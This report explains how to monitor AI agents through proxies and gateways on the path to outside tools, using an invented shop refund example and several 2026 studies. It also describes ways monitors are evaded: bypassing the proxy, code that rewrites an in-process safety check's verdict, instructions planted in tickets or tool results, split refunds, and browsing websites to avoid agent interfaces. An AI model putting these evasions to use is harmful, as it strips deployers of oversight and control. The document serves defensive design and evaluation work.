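# Monitoring AI agents from a proxy between the agent and outside systems

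## Where an AI agent can be watched

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing actions and taking them through tools such as a database, a payment system or an email account. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) compares language models to copilots, which produce content on request, and agents to autopilots, which plan and act towards a goal with little human involvement. His opening example is Operator, which OpenAI released in January 2025. It typed, clicked and scrolled in a web browser, and could order groceries or book a flight.

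An agent that waits for a person to approve every step saves that person little work, so organisations that use agents have a reason to leave much of the supervision to software. A monitor is a program that records what an agent does. A stronger monitor can also change an action, hold it until someone approves it, or refuse it, following a set of written rules called its policy. A monitor can be placed in a proxy, a program that the agent's requests pass through on their way to outside systems. If it works the same way whichever model made the request, it is called an intermediary monitor. Other monitors are placed closer to the model or further from it, and how much each can observe depends on how the agent acts.

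### From a request to a side effect

A language model by itself only produces text. To turn it into an agent, a developer writes a harness, a program that passes context to the model and carries out its tool calls. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) calls much the same thing scaffolding, and does not count a model alone as an agent.

The context contains the instructions, the conversation so far and a list of the available tools, with the arguments each one takes. The harness sends the context to the model provider, the company that runs the model and returns its outputs. If a customer asks where an order is, the model outputs a tool call, a structured request to run a named tool with given arguments. In this case, it requests the order look-up tool with the order's number. At this point nothing has changed in any outside system. The harness reads the request,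 applies any checks its author built in, and runs the tool, in this case by sending a message over the network to the shop's order system. The harness adds the system's reply to the context and sends the whole context to the model again. This loop repeats until the model writes a final answer or the harness stops it. The trace is the ordered record of messages, tool calls and results from one session.

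A side effect is a change that a tool call makes outside the model, such as a payment, a deleted file or a sent email. Refunding an order has a side effect because it moves money, while looking up the order leaves it unchanged. Some side effects can't be reversed. At least one ordinary program always sits between the model's request and the side effect, and it can be made to wait before carrying out the request.

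OpenAI introduced function calling in June 2023, according to the timeline in AI Engineer's *model context protocol*. A developer describes some functions, and the model writes the arguments for them in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data. This gave models and applications a way to communicate, but each developer still had to write the connection from the application to every outside system. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to address this. MCP is an open standard by which agents find and call tools offered by tool servers. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) puts monthly downloads of MCP software kits above 400 million. Downloads don't reliably measure the number of users, since automated builds fetch the same package repeatedly, but the figure makes MCP an obvious place to look for agent traffic.

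Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides MCP into hosts, clients and servers. The host is the application that contains the model's harness, and it creates one client for each server it connects to. Servers offer the tools. A server can be a program on the same machine, which usually exchanges text with its client directly through standard input and output, or a remote service that the client reaches over HTTP. The full conversation stays with the host. A server should receive only the context it needs and should be unable to see into other servers, which protects privacy but makes it harder to judge a call in context.

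Model Context Protocol (2026), the post announcing the protocol's July 2026 version, gives an example of a call to a remote server. The body contains the name of the tool, "search", its argument, the query "otters", and the name and version number of the calling application. Two headers repeat the request type and the tool name so that a gateway (a program that forwards traffic between networks) can route or authorise the call without opening the body. This may be enough for a search, but a gateway that reads only the headers of a refund call will miss the amount and the recipient, which are among the arguments. The example also has no field for the model that chose the action or the conversation that led to it. The new version drops the session identifier as well, so each request is self-contained, and an observer who wants to group several calls into one task needs another way to link them.

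The MCP standard does not require agents to use MCP. It covers only the exchange of context, not how an application uses its model. The same harness can call one service through MCP and another by a plain web request, and can also give the model a command line.

### Four places to stand

The model provider is at one end of the loop. Every turn, the harness sends it the context and it returns the next output, often after the model has written a chain of thought, the reasoning text that comes before an answer or an action. A monitor here can read the request for a refund and everything that came before it, but can't see what happens next. Unless the provider runs the tool on its own servers, the provider sees the result only when the harness sends it in the next turn, in whatever form the harness gives it.

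Monitoring can also run in the agent's own program, called the harness, or on the machine that hosts it. A check inside the harness can inspect each tool call before running it, using the whole conversation as context. Software on the host machine can record which programs the agent starts, which files it opens and which network connections it makes. When the agent runs a script the model wrote, this software can record the script's processes, whatever the model said the script would do.

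A proxy on the path between an agent and outside systems receives the agent's requests before they reach their destination. It can read both the exact arguments that will take effect and the replies. It receives the agent's conversation only if someone arranges to send it.

The last point where an agent can be watched is the receiving service, such as a bank, help desk or email company. Chan and colleagues point out that a tool's provider knows only the outputs that concern its own service. But it has records that nobody else in the chain holds. For example, a payment company can tell whether the money moved and whether the same card has already received several refunds from other shops this week.

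People often confuse where a monitor sits with who operates it. The deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to work and gives it access to systems, can run a proxy in its own data centre or rent one. In a partner statement published with the 2026 release of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), Microsoft says its Foundry service brings many tools together behind a single MCP endpoint and centralises governance, identity and observability there. Microsoft operates that endpoint, which sits on the path between the agent and the tools, while the deployer's model may come from another company. With Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic, the harness runs on the customer's computer, so the model provider writes any check in that harness, but the check runs on the deployer's machine.

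A monitor's position determines what it can see and stop. Its operator decides whose rules it applies and who may read its records, and is the party most likely to be contacted when it fails. Here, "monitoring inside the deployer's own system" means only monitoring in the harness or on the host machine, so a proxy that the deployer runs still counts as a monitor on the path.

A proxy that runs on the same computer as the harness is a borderline case. It works from requests and replies, so it counts as part of the path between the agent and outside systems. But an agent with command-line access to that computer may be able to switch the proxy off or open a connection that bypasses it. Computer security researchers recognized this weakness long before language models existed.

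### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported an expert panel's finding that no commercial machine could do this safely. Manufacturers had assumed that users were friendly and violations were accidental, and their controls served to contain errors. The panel worried that a malicious user with a legitimate account could write a program that modified the operating system to bypass these controls.

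An agent that can write and run code is in a similar position, with a legitimate account and a general-purpose computer. The mechanism that contains it has to do much the same job whether the agent makes a mistake, pursues a goal its deployer did not intend, or follows instructions that a stranger planted in a customer's message.

The Air Force work produced the reference monitor, a mechanism between everything that makes requests (users and programs) and everything they might access (files, devices, data). It allows or denies each request according to a policy, and it has to meet four conditions.

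- The system always invokes it. A check that runs only on the first request of a session, or lapses when traffic is heavy, fails this condition.
- Nobody can bypass it. There must be no second route to the same file or service.
- It is tamper-proof, so that those it controls cannot alter its code or its rules.
- It is small enough for people to verify. Analysis and tests have to be able to cover all of it.

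The panel had a practical reason to care about the last of these. Teams of hired attackers were already testing military systems, and Anderson notes that every known attempt had succeeded. He adds that a failed attempt would still have left the system's security unknown. Only a design that people can examine in full justifies more confidence. A proxy that applies a page of fixed rules could plausibly come close to this standard. A proxy that uses a second language model to judge each call may catch things that fixed rules miss, but it cannot come close to the standard, at least with present methods of analysing such models.

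Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) includes complete mediation among its design principles. This principle, reproduced on the course page *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles*, requires the system to check that every access to every object is authorized. For an agent, that means checking every relevant action and leaving no path around the check. According to the same passage, even systems built with security as a priority contain flaws that open such paths, and no complete method existed for keeping flaws out of large general-purpose systems.

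A system's trusted computing base is the set of hardware and software components on which its security depends. Programs outside the base can misbehave without breaking the security policy, but a fault inside it can break the policy. "Trusted" means that people have to rely on these components, whether or not they are trustworthy. A proxy is appealing largely because it can keep the model and most of the harness outside the base, provided it mediates every consequential action. The deployer can then limit what the model can do without first determining its goals. However, the proxy itself becomes part of the base, along with the network rules that force traffic through it and the store that holds its passwords.

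Anderson's panel rejected security as an add-on to existing systems and held that retrofits had little chance of working. Many monitoring proxies are retrofits of this kind, added in front of an agent that already has open network access and its own passwords. Until the deployer closes the agent's other routes to outside systems, the proxy can monitor only the traffic that passes through it.

Even a perfectly engineered reference monitor checks only whether a request is within the requester's authority. A support agent has authority to issue refunds, so a refund to the wrong person can pass every such check.

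### Spreading the work across organisations

The Air Force could, in principle, control the whole machine, but an AI agent's action may pass through systems run by a model provider, a deployer, a cloud company and a payment firm, none of which controls the entire route. Chan and colleagues considered this problem and assessed three kinds of measure for improving visibility, their term for information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used.

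An agent identifier lets other parties see that an agent is involved, and possibly which one. In a request to a service, it could be as simple as an extra header. It might link to an "agent card" describing the underlying system and its test results, the particular agent's tools and permissions, and the people and companies responsible for it. Such an identifier would supply some of the information missing from the specimen MCP request.

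Real-time monitoring examines activity as it occurs, and flags or filters it. Chan and colleagues expect software to do this, given the speed and number of agents. Kolt warns that monitoring might fail for agents that make uninterpretable decisions at unprecedented speed and scale. Automation deals with the speed but doesn't make the decisions easier to interpret. Because the monitor must decide immediately, Chan and colleagues think it is best suited to enforcing clear rules, such as limits on permitted tools, caps on usage or a ban on sending out sensitive data. It could also pause a large transaction until the user confirms it, much as a bank suspends an account when it suspects fraud. A monitor that watches one agent at a time would miss problems that appear only across many agents, such as a group colluding to keep prices high.

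Activity logs record inputs and outputs for later investigation. Real-time monitoring is separate and can work without storing anything, which matters to business customers with secrets to protect. A deployer's log is more useful for investigating how a tool affected the agent's behaviour, while the tool provider's log may be more useful for investigating the effects of the tool itself.

In their paper, "deployer" means whoever operates an AI system and serves it to users, including a company that serves only the model. Their statement that the deployer can see an agent's inputs and outputs therefore covers two organisations that this report distinguishes, the model provider and the deployer, which stand in different places.

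The paper also describes a role for tool and service providers, as "distributed enforcement mechanisms." A bank, for example, could refuse requests from agents without an identifier from a trusted source. Since agents need outside services to get much done, such refusals would put pressure even on people who run an agent on their own hardware, where no company serving the model can watch it. For large operations of that kind, the authors also look to compute providers, which supply the hardware. The authors do not call for any of these measures to be put in place immediately, and they worry that the measures would lead to surveillance of the people behind the agents and give more power to the few companies whose agents every service accepts.

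They also note that an agent could get around such monitoring by ignoring the interface meant for software and using the website as a person would. Tests that tell humans from machines might help, and so might requiring proof of identity for risky actions, though an agent could forge or steal documents. The authors expected many users and developers to keep using the proper interfaces anyway, for convenience. The record since then is mixed. Operator, which worked by clicking and typing in a browser, came out seven months after they presented the paper, but MCP has since become a common way to make the kind of structured call they had in mind.

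### A refund in eight steps

One invented example illustrates all four places where an agent can be watched. A customer tells an online shop that her parcel never arrived and asks for a refund. The shop is the deployer, and its support agent handles her request in eight steps.

1. The agent reads the ticket. An outside company runs the shop's help desk and offers it through a remote MCP server, so the harness sends a tool call over the internet and receives the text of the complaint.
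2. It looks up the order. The order system has no MCP server, and one of the harness's tools sends it a direct web request.
3. It runs a script in its sandbox, a closed-off environment for executing code. The model has written a few lines that work out the refund from the price, a discount and the postage.
4. It writes a file, a short note on the case, through a tool server on the same machine as the harness.
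5. It searches the web for the courier's rules on lost parcels. The model provider runs this tool on its own servers and feeds the results to the model there.
6. It asks another company's agent for a delivery record. The courier has an agent with its own model, harness and tools, which replies that the parcel went back to a depot.
7. It issues the refund through the payment company's remote MCP server, and the money leaves the shop's account.
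8. It sends the customer an email through a remote MCP server. The outgoing message triggers a rule that someone at the shop once set up in the customer database, and the rule closes her account. No tool call asked for that.

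## The case for the intermediary: how a proxy handles one tool call

Until step 7 of the refund, the shop can stop its agent without losing any money. The model may have misread the complaint, its script may have applied the wrong discount, or a stranger may have planted an instruction in the ticket, but the payment company hasn't received a request yet. People who favour monitoring from a proxy base their case on this fact. An agent's decision takes effect when a request reaches an outside system, and that request contains the tool's name and exact arguments, however the model arrived at them.

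Ordinary permissions don't settle whether such a request should go ahead. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, separate access control, which decides what data someone may read, from action control, which is applied at the tool call and decides what an agent may do with its tools at that moment. Millstone (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, argues that without action control, an agent can do something outside its job even when every request carries a valid credential. An agent with a person's credential can reach everything that person can reach, but doesn't use the credential as the person would. His remedy, Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement, puts a boundary around the tools and outside the agent's reasoning.

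A control on the tool call can also work with any model. Son (2026) points out in *Governed MCP* that every MCP tool call uses the same protocol method, so one gateway can check calls from any agent framework, even after a developer switches frameworks. The shop might rent a model from a provider this month and next month run one on its own hardware, where no provider can watch it. The proxy could still check refunds, because they have to reach the payment company whichever model the shop uses.

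This gives the shop a single off switch. In Amazon Web Services' agent gateway, one unconditional rule blocks every tool call, and a slightly longer rule blocks only the refund tool. During an incident, the shop can stop all refunds without first working out which agent is misbehaving or which model it runs on.

### Step 7, from connection to reply

To put a proxy in the path, the shop replaces the payment server's address in the harness's settings with the proxy's address. The harness then connects to the proxy as if it were the payment server.

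The proxy has to identify the calling agent from something the model doesn't write. If the agent's name were one of the call's arguments, an instruction hidden in a ticket could make the model put the finance director's name there. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* describes a gateway that takes the name from the login token sent with the request. Tuskira's open-source gateway, described in Help Net Security's *AI Agent Gateway*, uses a key tied to a role, plus a named profile that lists the tools an agent may use. By default, unless the administrator has bound the key to a profile, the caller can name any profile in a request header, so anyone who steals that key can choose their own permissions.

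Next, the proxy parses the call into an actor, an action, a resource and arguments. Here the actor is the support agent, the action is issuing a refund, the resource is the payment gateway, and the arguments are an order number, an amount of $48 and the card used to pay for the order.

The headers that MCP added in July 2026 leave out the amount by default, so a proxy that enforces a spending limit has to read the body as well. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body for agent software, welcomes the headers because any proxy or policy engine can read the caller's identity and the operation on every request. A tool server can also ask clients to copy chosen arguments into headers, but the MCP specification excludes arguments of the general number type, so the proxy could find 4850 cents in a header but not 48.50 dollars. The specification also forbids gateways to trust the copied values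 for security decisions, since a model or a malicious client may have influenced them. A dishonest client could put an order look-up in the header and a refund in the body. Any server that processes the body must reject such a mismatch, but a gateway that reads only headers has to rely on the server to do so. *MCP goes stateless with headers. Do you need an MCP-native data plane?* (Posta, 2026) argues that forwarding on headers alone opens new routes of attack. Posta writes for a gateway project that reads the full protocol, so he has an interest in the answer, but the specification's warnings support his argument.

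The proxy then compares the parsed call with the shop's policy. In Cedar, the language for authorisation rules that AWS uses, the shop's rule might look like this:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"support-agent",
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource == Gateway::"payments"
)
when { context.input.amount <= 100 };
```

The rule lets the support agent issue refunds of up to $100 through the payments gateway. Cedar denies any request that no rule permits, and a matching "forbid" rule overrides every "permit" rule.

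Even rules this short can contain mistakes. AWS's example is meant to allow refunds of $500 or less, but its condition requires an amount below 500, so the gateway would refuse a refund of exactly $500. A larger problem is that the gateway applies each Cedar rule to one request at a time, so ten refunds of $100 to the same card would all pass.

*Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) describes a proxy that can track running totals and ask a person for approval. The person or company responsible for the agent signs a mandate, a machine-readable document that lists the tools the agent may use. For each tool, the mandate sets limits on the arguments, an optional quota such as a total amount per week, and one of three levels of oversight: automatic, confirmed by a person, or forbidden.

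- If the signatures, dates, conditions, arguments and quota all check out and the tool is automatic, the proxy permits the call.
- If they check out and the tool needs confirmation, the proxy holds the call for a person.
- In every other case, including a missing mandate or an unknown tool, it denies the call.

This decision doesn't involve a language model. Racioppi deliberately keeps the rules too simple to become programs, so that the proxy can explain each condition in one line. When the proxy holds a call, it shows the reviewer the call alongside the clause that required confirmation. It also sets the request aside so the connection doesn't have to stay open until the reviewer responds.

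Racioppi's design separates the policy decision point, which decides how to handle each call, from the policy enforcement point, which intercepts the call and applies the decision. The enforcement point can then be very small, which helps meet the requirement that a reference monitor be verifiable. Several enforcement points can share one decision point, so the shop can change a limit in one place. But if an enforcement point can't reach the decision point, it has to fail closed, meaning that it refuses the calls, and the shop's refunds stop until someone repairs the connection.

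The $48 refund is within the limit, so the proxy allows it. In Tuskira's gateway, the proxy only then fetches the payment company's real credential from an encrypted store and attaches it to the outgoing request. The agent never holds the credential. Without such a gateway, teams often copy credentials into the settings files of every agent on every laptop, and anyone who obtains one of those files gets the credentials too. With the gateway, a stolen file contains only a gateway key, which works only within the limits of its profile. However, keeping the credentials in the proxy makes it a more valuable target for thieves.

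When Tuskira's gateway refuses a call, it returns an error to the agent and logs the attempt, and the payment company receives nothing. The gateway checks each call when it is made, even if it has already hidden the tool from the agent's list, because an attacker may persuade an agent to call a tool it was never shown. The model receives the refusal as another tool result. It may then give up, ask a person, or try two smaller refunds. The possibility of split refunds is a good reason to have a quota.

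The payment server's reply also passes through the proxy. It might contain more of the customer's details than the agent needs, or text from a compromised server meant to steer the model's next action. Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* shows rules in AWS's gateway that call filters for prompt attacks and for sensitive information such as passwords, and another type of rule that suppresses output. Racioppi proposes checking that replies have the expected structure, which would catch an unexpected field but not malicious instructions in a field meant for text. Son's gateway doesn't inspect replies yet, although he regards instructions hidden in tool results as the strongest remaining class of attack.

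### The record and the chain

Finally, the proxy logs the decision. An entry for the refund might look like this:

```
record      4182
time        2026-10-07 14:03:22 UTC
agent       support-agent
tool        payments / issue_refund
arguments   order 7731; 48.00 USD; card [commitment 9f2c...]
rule        refund-limit, version 3
decision    allow
reply       accepted, refund 5520
previous    a41e...
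hash        c07b...
```

The version number matters because the shop may change its limit next week, and an investigator will want to know which limit applied. In place of the card number, the record holds a commitment, which is a short string computed from the number and a secret random value. The shop can later prove which card was used by revealing both. Racioppi uses this technique to reduce the personal data in the log.

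The last two lines protect the log against editing. A cryptographic hash function turns any text into a short string, and changing even one character of the text produces a different string. In a hash chain, each record's hash covers both the record and the hash before it:

h_i = H(h_{i−1} ∥ r_i)

Here r_i is the content of record i, h_{i−1} is the previous record's hash, ∥ means joining the two, and H is the hash function. Suppose someone changes the amount in record 4182 from 48 to 28. The record no longer matches its hash. If they recompute that hash, record 4183 no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log.

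An operator who controls the whole log can alter a record and recompute every later hash. Racioppi's design therefore sends a summary of recent records to an outside timestamping service at intervals, so a rewritten log wouldn't match the summaries. He concedes that an operator could still suppress a record before the next summary goes out. In *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026), the proxy signs each record, and a checking program detects altered records and records missing from the end of the local log. The program can't detect a proxy that gives different logs to different people. In Son's system, the chain starts again each time the machine restarts, so the hashes don't link records from before a restart to those after it.

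A hash chain cannot reveal an event that nobody logged. If a refund reaches the payment company by another route, records 4182 and 4183 still link correctly. Events can also go unlogged inside a proxy. Son's paper states that the gateway records every decision, but in the published algorithm, the branch that refuses calls when the checking model is unavailable does not write a record. If the software follows the algorithm, an outage would leave an intact chain with no trace of the calls refused during it.

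The hashes and timestamps cover only what the proxy wrote, so an auditor also needs the payment company's own list of refunds to find missing calls. Without such a list, they can't support Racioppi's claim that an auditor could verify the log's completeness as well as its integrity without trusting the operator. Racioppi plans to test completeness by comparing the log with the calls that tool servers receive while testers deliberately restart the proxy and cut off its decision service. He aims to have a record of every call, but he has no results yet because the system is still being built.

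### Where to install the proxy

The refund passed through an MCP gateway, which is one of several ways to put a proxy in an agent's path. Each requires the shop to change something different.

| Placement | What the deployer changes | What the proxy can read |
|---|---|---|
| MCP gateway | The addresses of the tool servers in each harness's settings | Tool lists, tool names, arguments and results, for MCP servers behind the gateway |
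| Local wrapper | The command that starts a tool server, so that the wrapper starts it | The same messages for one server on the agent's machine, even when they never cross a network |
| Egress proxy that decrypts traffic | The network's routes, and the agent machine's list of trusted certificate issuers, which must include the proxy | Web requests to any service, as addresses and data fields, usually without a tool's name |
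| Sidecar | The template that launches each agent, so that a proxy starts beside it and receives its traffic | One agent's traffic, in as much detail as the proxy inside the sidecar can decode |

In the refund example, an MCP gateway can read step 7 in full but misses step 2, the direct web request to the order system. An egress proxy, which handles traffic leaving the agent's environment, receives both but has to decrypt them before it can read them. It does this by presenting its own certificate in place of the destination's, so programs that accept only the destination's real certificate will stop working. To read an amount of money, it also needs the format each company's web interface uses. A local wrapper can check step 4, in which the agent writes a note through a tool server on its own machine. A sidecar serves only one agent, so it is easy to tell which agent sent a request, but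 the shop has to keep many copies up to date. Some actions bypass all four, such as a script that changes a file without calling a tool.

An agent can bypass the proxy unless the tool servers reject connections from anything else. Racioppi's servers accept connections only from the proxy, using mutual TLS, in which each side proves its identity with a certificate. An agent that found the payment server's address still couldn't connect to it. He also says a company can add the proxy without modifying agents or servers, but this is hard to combine with mutual TLS, because a server that now accepts any valid login must change its settings to require the proxy's certificate. The shop can do this for the servers it runs, but the payment company might not offer the option, and the shop would then have to ensure that the proxy holds the only working credential.

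Racioppi has not measured how much delay his proxy adds. His target for 95 percent of automatic decisions is a delay of no more than 5 percent of the typical time a tool takes. For a refund that takes 600 milliseconds, the limit would be 30 milliseconds.

Ameur and colleagues use a local wrapper to deal with tools that change after a user has approved them. Their main example is Desktop Commander, a tool server that runs commands on a computer. In one release, its command tool accepted only a command and a time limit. The next release added an argument that chooses which interpreter runs the command. Every old call still worked, so a programmer would call the update compatible. But a rule written for commands in one interpreter no longer determines what may run once the agent can choose another. The shop's refund rule has the same weakness. If the payment company added an optional argument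 for a different recipient, a $48 refund to a stranger would satisfy the $100 limit.

Their test compares the tool's old schema S, the formal description of its arguments, with the new schema S′. Let K be the arguments that carry authority because they decide what the tool acts on, where data goes or how something runs. Let π_K[S] be the set of values that calls accepted under S can give to K. The approval carries over only if

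π_K[S′] ⊆ π_K[S]

The new schema must not allow any value that the old one ruled out for an argument that carries authority. The proxy assumes that an argument carries authority unless someone has marked it as harmless. The old Desktop Commander schema had no interpreter argument. The new one accepts any string for it, so the proxy suspends the tool and asks the user.

Ameur and colleagues compared 604 releases of 39 public MCP servers to find out how often such changes occur. They found 580 compatible changes to tools, of which 412 widened something. At least 76 added or widened an argument that carries authority. Most of these were in six servers, so the sample shows that the problem exists but not how common it is elsewhere. They also examined eight products, including development kits and desktop applications. None of the six whose behaviour they could determine asked users to approve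 a tool again after it was widened.

Their rule would have required 645 new approvals across those releases. Requiring approval after every schema change would have meant 1,197, and requiring it only when old calls break would have meant 617 but let all 412 widenings through. The researchers worry that even 645 requests could lead people to click "yes" without reading. The rule also can't help if a server keeps its schema but changes what the tool does.

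The wrapper adds 0.47 milliseconds to each call and 1.1 milliseconds to each request for the tool list. Each time a tool changes, the wrapper also makes one decision about it, which typically takes 22 milliseconds and 10.5 seconds in the worst case. The agent's calls wait until that decision is made.

Son places the control deeper, in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Many safety checks are libraries that run inside the agent's own program. Son shows that a few lines of code can skip such a library, replace its checking function, or change its verdict from "refuse" to "allow" before anything reads it. In his experimental operating system, agents run in a sandbox and must go through the kernel to call a tool. A gateway in the kernel checks the call's format, the agent's trust level and its rate of calls. It also looks for known attack phrases, checks the call against a set of fixed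 principles, and uses a language model to judge whether the call is dangerous. If that model isn't available, the gateway refuses every call.

The fixed checks and the log entry together take 11.3 microseconds, about a hundredth of a millisecond. The model's judgement takes between 332 and 556 milliseconds, depending on the model, which limits the gateway to roughly three calls a second. Son measured these times on a conventional system, and longer prompts on his own operating system took 2.6 seconds each. He also tested the gateway on 101 tool calls that he had labelled himself. The full gateway caught 30 of the 37 dangerous calls and refused 9 of the 64 harmless ones. Without the model, it caught only 10 dangerous calls. The test is small and Son also built the system, but his results suggest that deployers who want a proxy to judge intent can expect delays tens of thousands of times longer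 than those of fixed rules.

To adopt this system, the shop would have to move its agents to a new operating system. It can't yet connect to remote MCP servers over HTTP, so it couldn't carry the refund. Son lists 59 routes from agents to the system, six of which remain unchecked, and he has withdrawn an earlier claim that the gateway covered every route.

### How far "model-agnostic" goes

The enforcement point is independent of the model. Ameur and colleagues tested their wrapper with a script in place of a language model. The script followed a planted instruction, and they consider this test sufficient because the wrapper's decision depends only on the tool list and the call. Likewise, the proxy enforces the $100 limit on refunds by refusing a $480 request, whichever model sends it.

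The policy, however, may be written with a particular model in mind. Racioppi's mandates explicitly include the model and its version in the agent's identity, so a shop that swapped models would presumably have to sign a new mandate. That is a sensible precaution, though it gives up some of the convenience that attracts people to proxies.

Elsewhere the dependence is harder to see. The shop might allow ten order look-ups a minute because its current agent never makes more than five. A new model that sends its look-ups in batches could hit that limit on its first day. *AgentGuardian* (2026) describes a system that learns its access rules, including the order in which an agent uses its tools. In one example, a research agent lists files, then reads them, then searches the web. A replacement model might search first, which would break the learned rule without causing any harm.

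Detectors that learn what normal behaviour looks like carry the greatest risk of this kind. In *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains*, Sanna (2025) collected 1,198 traces from agents running on six models. Half the traces were normal, and the other half came from agents whose context had been planted with malicious examples or whose tools had been tampered with. Sanna trained a detector on each model's traces, using 51 measurements such as the delay between steps, the variety of tools and the size of outputs. The detectors were right 92.7 percent of the time on the model they had learned from, but only 49.2 percent of the time on the other models, which is no better than chance.

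Sanna attributes the failure mainly to timing, which varied a great deal between models, while the sequence of actions stayed fairly stable. When he trained on all six models and told the detector which model had produced each trace, accuracy recovered to 90.6 percent. This fix weakens his claim, because the proxy has to know which model made a call, and a standard MCP request has no field for that. The result also covers only models in the training data, so it doesn't show how the detector would perform on a new one. He also simulated the attacks and kept only those that measurably changed the agent's behaviour, which probably inflates the 92.7 percent figure.

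Other experiments found a much smaller loss. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) used traces from four models doing identical tasks to build automata, which are maps of which action tends to follow which. It treats unlikely steps as signs of trouble and scores each step as −log₂ P(a_t | q_t), where P is the probability of action a_t when the agent is in state q_t. A step with a probability of one in eight scores 3, and one with a probability of one half scores 1. The test of how well the maps predict failure is the chance that a failed trace ranks above a successful one, where 0.5 is guesswork. Moving from one model to another lowered this chance by 0.05 to 0.15, but it averaged at least 0.68 in every set of tasks. The maps record the order of actions, which Sanna also found stable, so the two results conflict less than they first appear to.

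*OpenClawBench* (2026) tested the case that matters most to a deployer, a model the detector has never encountered. A detector trained on traces from five models and tested on a sixth scored 0.767 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that balances missed cases against false alarms. A detector also trained on traces from the sixth model scored 0.793. Training on several models seems to prevent most of the drop in performance on an unfamiliar one, at least here, but this was a single run with a controlled set of tools.

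A change of tools may hurt a detector's performance more than a change of model. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports that detectors trained on one collection of agent tasks and tested on another scored between 0.473 and 0.520 on the same ranking measure, about the same as guessing. Detectors of the same kinds scored between 0.741 and 0.996 when they were trained on other tasks within the second collection. A company that buys a detector trained on another company's agents therefore has to test it on its own tools, even if both companies use the same model.

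When the proxy uses a language model to judge calls, its decisions also depend on which model it uses. Son tested three models as judges on general prompts. All three blocked between 98 and 99 percent of harmful requests outside the copyright category, and he concludes that his method doesn't depend on the model. But on a set of safe prompts that are easy to mistake for dangerous ones, one model refused 52 percent and another 86 percent. If those rates carried over to borderline tool calls, replacing the judge could delay many more legitimate refunds, even if the agent and the written policy stayed the same.

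## What proxies have prevented and missed in tests

Before putting a proxy in front of its payment company, the shop will want to know how many harmful calls the proxy would stop and how much legitimate work it would hold up. Millstone measured both for Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement (OBPE), his proposed boundary around an agent's tools.

### A ceiling that an agent's policy can only lower

OBPE has two tiers of policy. The data policy owner is the person or team responsible for a source of data, such as the shop's customer records, and writes an owner policy that sets the most any agent may do with that source. The people who build an agent can add a policy for that agent alone, but it can only remove permissions that the owner policy grants.

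When both policies apply, the proxy keeps only what passes both. Suppose the support agent asks for a list of n complaints. The owner policy lets agents see a set of fields F_S, while the agent's own policy allows the set F_A and no more than 100 records. The agent then receives

the fields in F_S ∩ F_A, for at most min(n, 100) records

Adding a restriction can therefore never give the agent more access, and the order in which the proxy reads the rules doesn't matter. Millstone proves both properties for a formal model of the system. The proofs assume that every call passes through the proxy, that the proxy correctly identifies the calling agent, and that it has an accurate description of each tool's data. The proofs can't show that the owner chose a sensible ceiling.

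The shop's $100 rule either allows or refuses a refund, but OBPE can also narrow a call or its response. Before a search goes out, the proxy can add a condition so that it covers only one team's records. It can also remove a field from an update. When a response comes back, the proxy can drop whole records, strip fields, or mask values such as passwords inside a longer text. If a customer has pasted a password into her complaint, the agent can still summarise the complaint without seeing the password. With a proxy that could only allow or refuse, the agent would either see the password or be unable to read the complaint.

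### The test and its main result

Millstone built mock versions of Jira, which companies use to track tasks and software bugs, and ServiceNow, which they use for internal support requests. The mocks let him record exactly which data entered a model's context and which records changed. He wrote 71 tasks and ran each one three times under each of 17 combinations of model and protection, for a total of 3,621 trials. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini.

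In the main comparison, every agent's prompt included six rules for handling data, and half the trials added OBPE. A trial counted as a trace failure if protected data entered the agent's context, if an exact protected value appeared in its final answer, or if a forbidden change went through. Software identified these failures from the records. A language model judged whether the agent fulfilled the task and whether it achieved what Millstone calls "safe-useful" completion, which means doing permitted work without leaking anything.

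| Outcome, all four models | Prompt rules only | Prompt rules and OBPE |
|---|---|---|
| Any trace failure | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Protected data entered the context | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Exact protected value in the final answer | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Forbidden change completed | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Task fulfilled | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Safe and useful | 22.0% | 58.9% |

The prompt rules reduced the share of answers containing an exact protected value from 27.5 percent to 3.7 percent. But they barely changed how often protected data entered the context, which happened in 55.1 percent of trials without the rules. The rules mostly kept agents from repeating protected data they had already read, and a later tool call could still send that data somewhere else.

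The drop from 57.6 to 0.2 percent overstates the evidence a little because many of the tasks are similar. The 71 tasks fall into 35 groups of related scenarios. The largest group has 12 tasks, and 23 groups have only one. Millstone's preferred estimate, which weights every group equally, is a reduction of 41.2 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 27.7 to 54.9. OBPE did better in 23 of the 34 groups he could compare and tied in the other 11.

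In 20 of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 played a user trying to break the policy, and could change its approach after each reply for up to 15 turns. It caused a trace failure in 173 of 231 completed runs against agents with only the prompt rules, and in 2 of 227 against agents that also had OBPE. The attacker didn't know the policy and didn't try to attack the proxy's own software, so a better-informed one might do better.

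### Fewer tasks finished, more finished safely

OBPE reduced the share of fulfilled tasks by 18 points, but safe and useful completion rose by 21.8 points (group-weighted estimate, interval 9.5 to 35.2). Both can be true because the judge marks a task as fulfilled even when the agent did something the policy forbids, such as making an update that the user requested.

At the rates in the table, agents with prompt rules alone would fulfil 79 tasks in 100 trials, but only 22 of those would be safe and useful. With OBPE they would fulfil 61, and 59 would be safe and useful. Many of the tasks that agents no longer fulfilled with OBPE were ones the data's owner didn't want done, or didn't want done that way.

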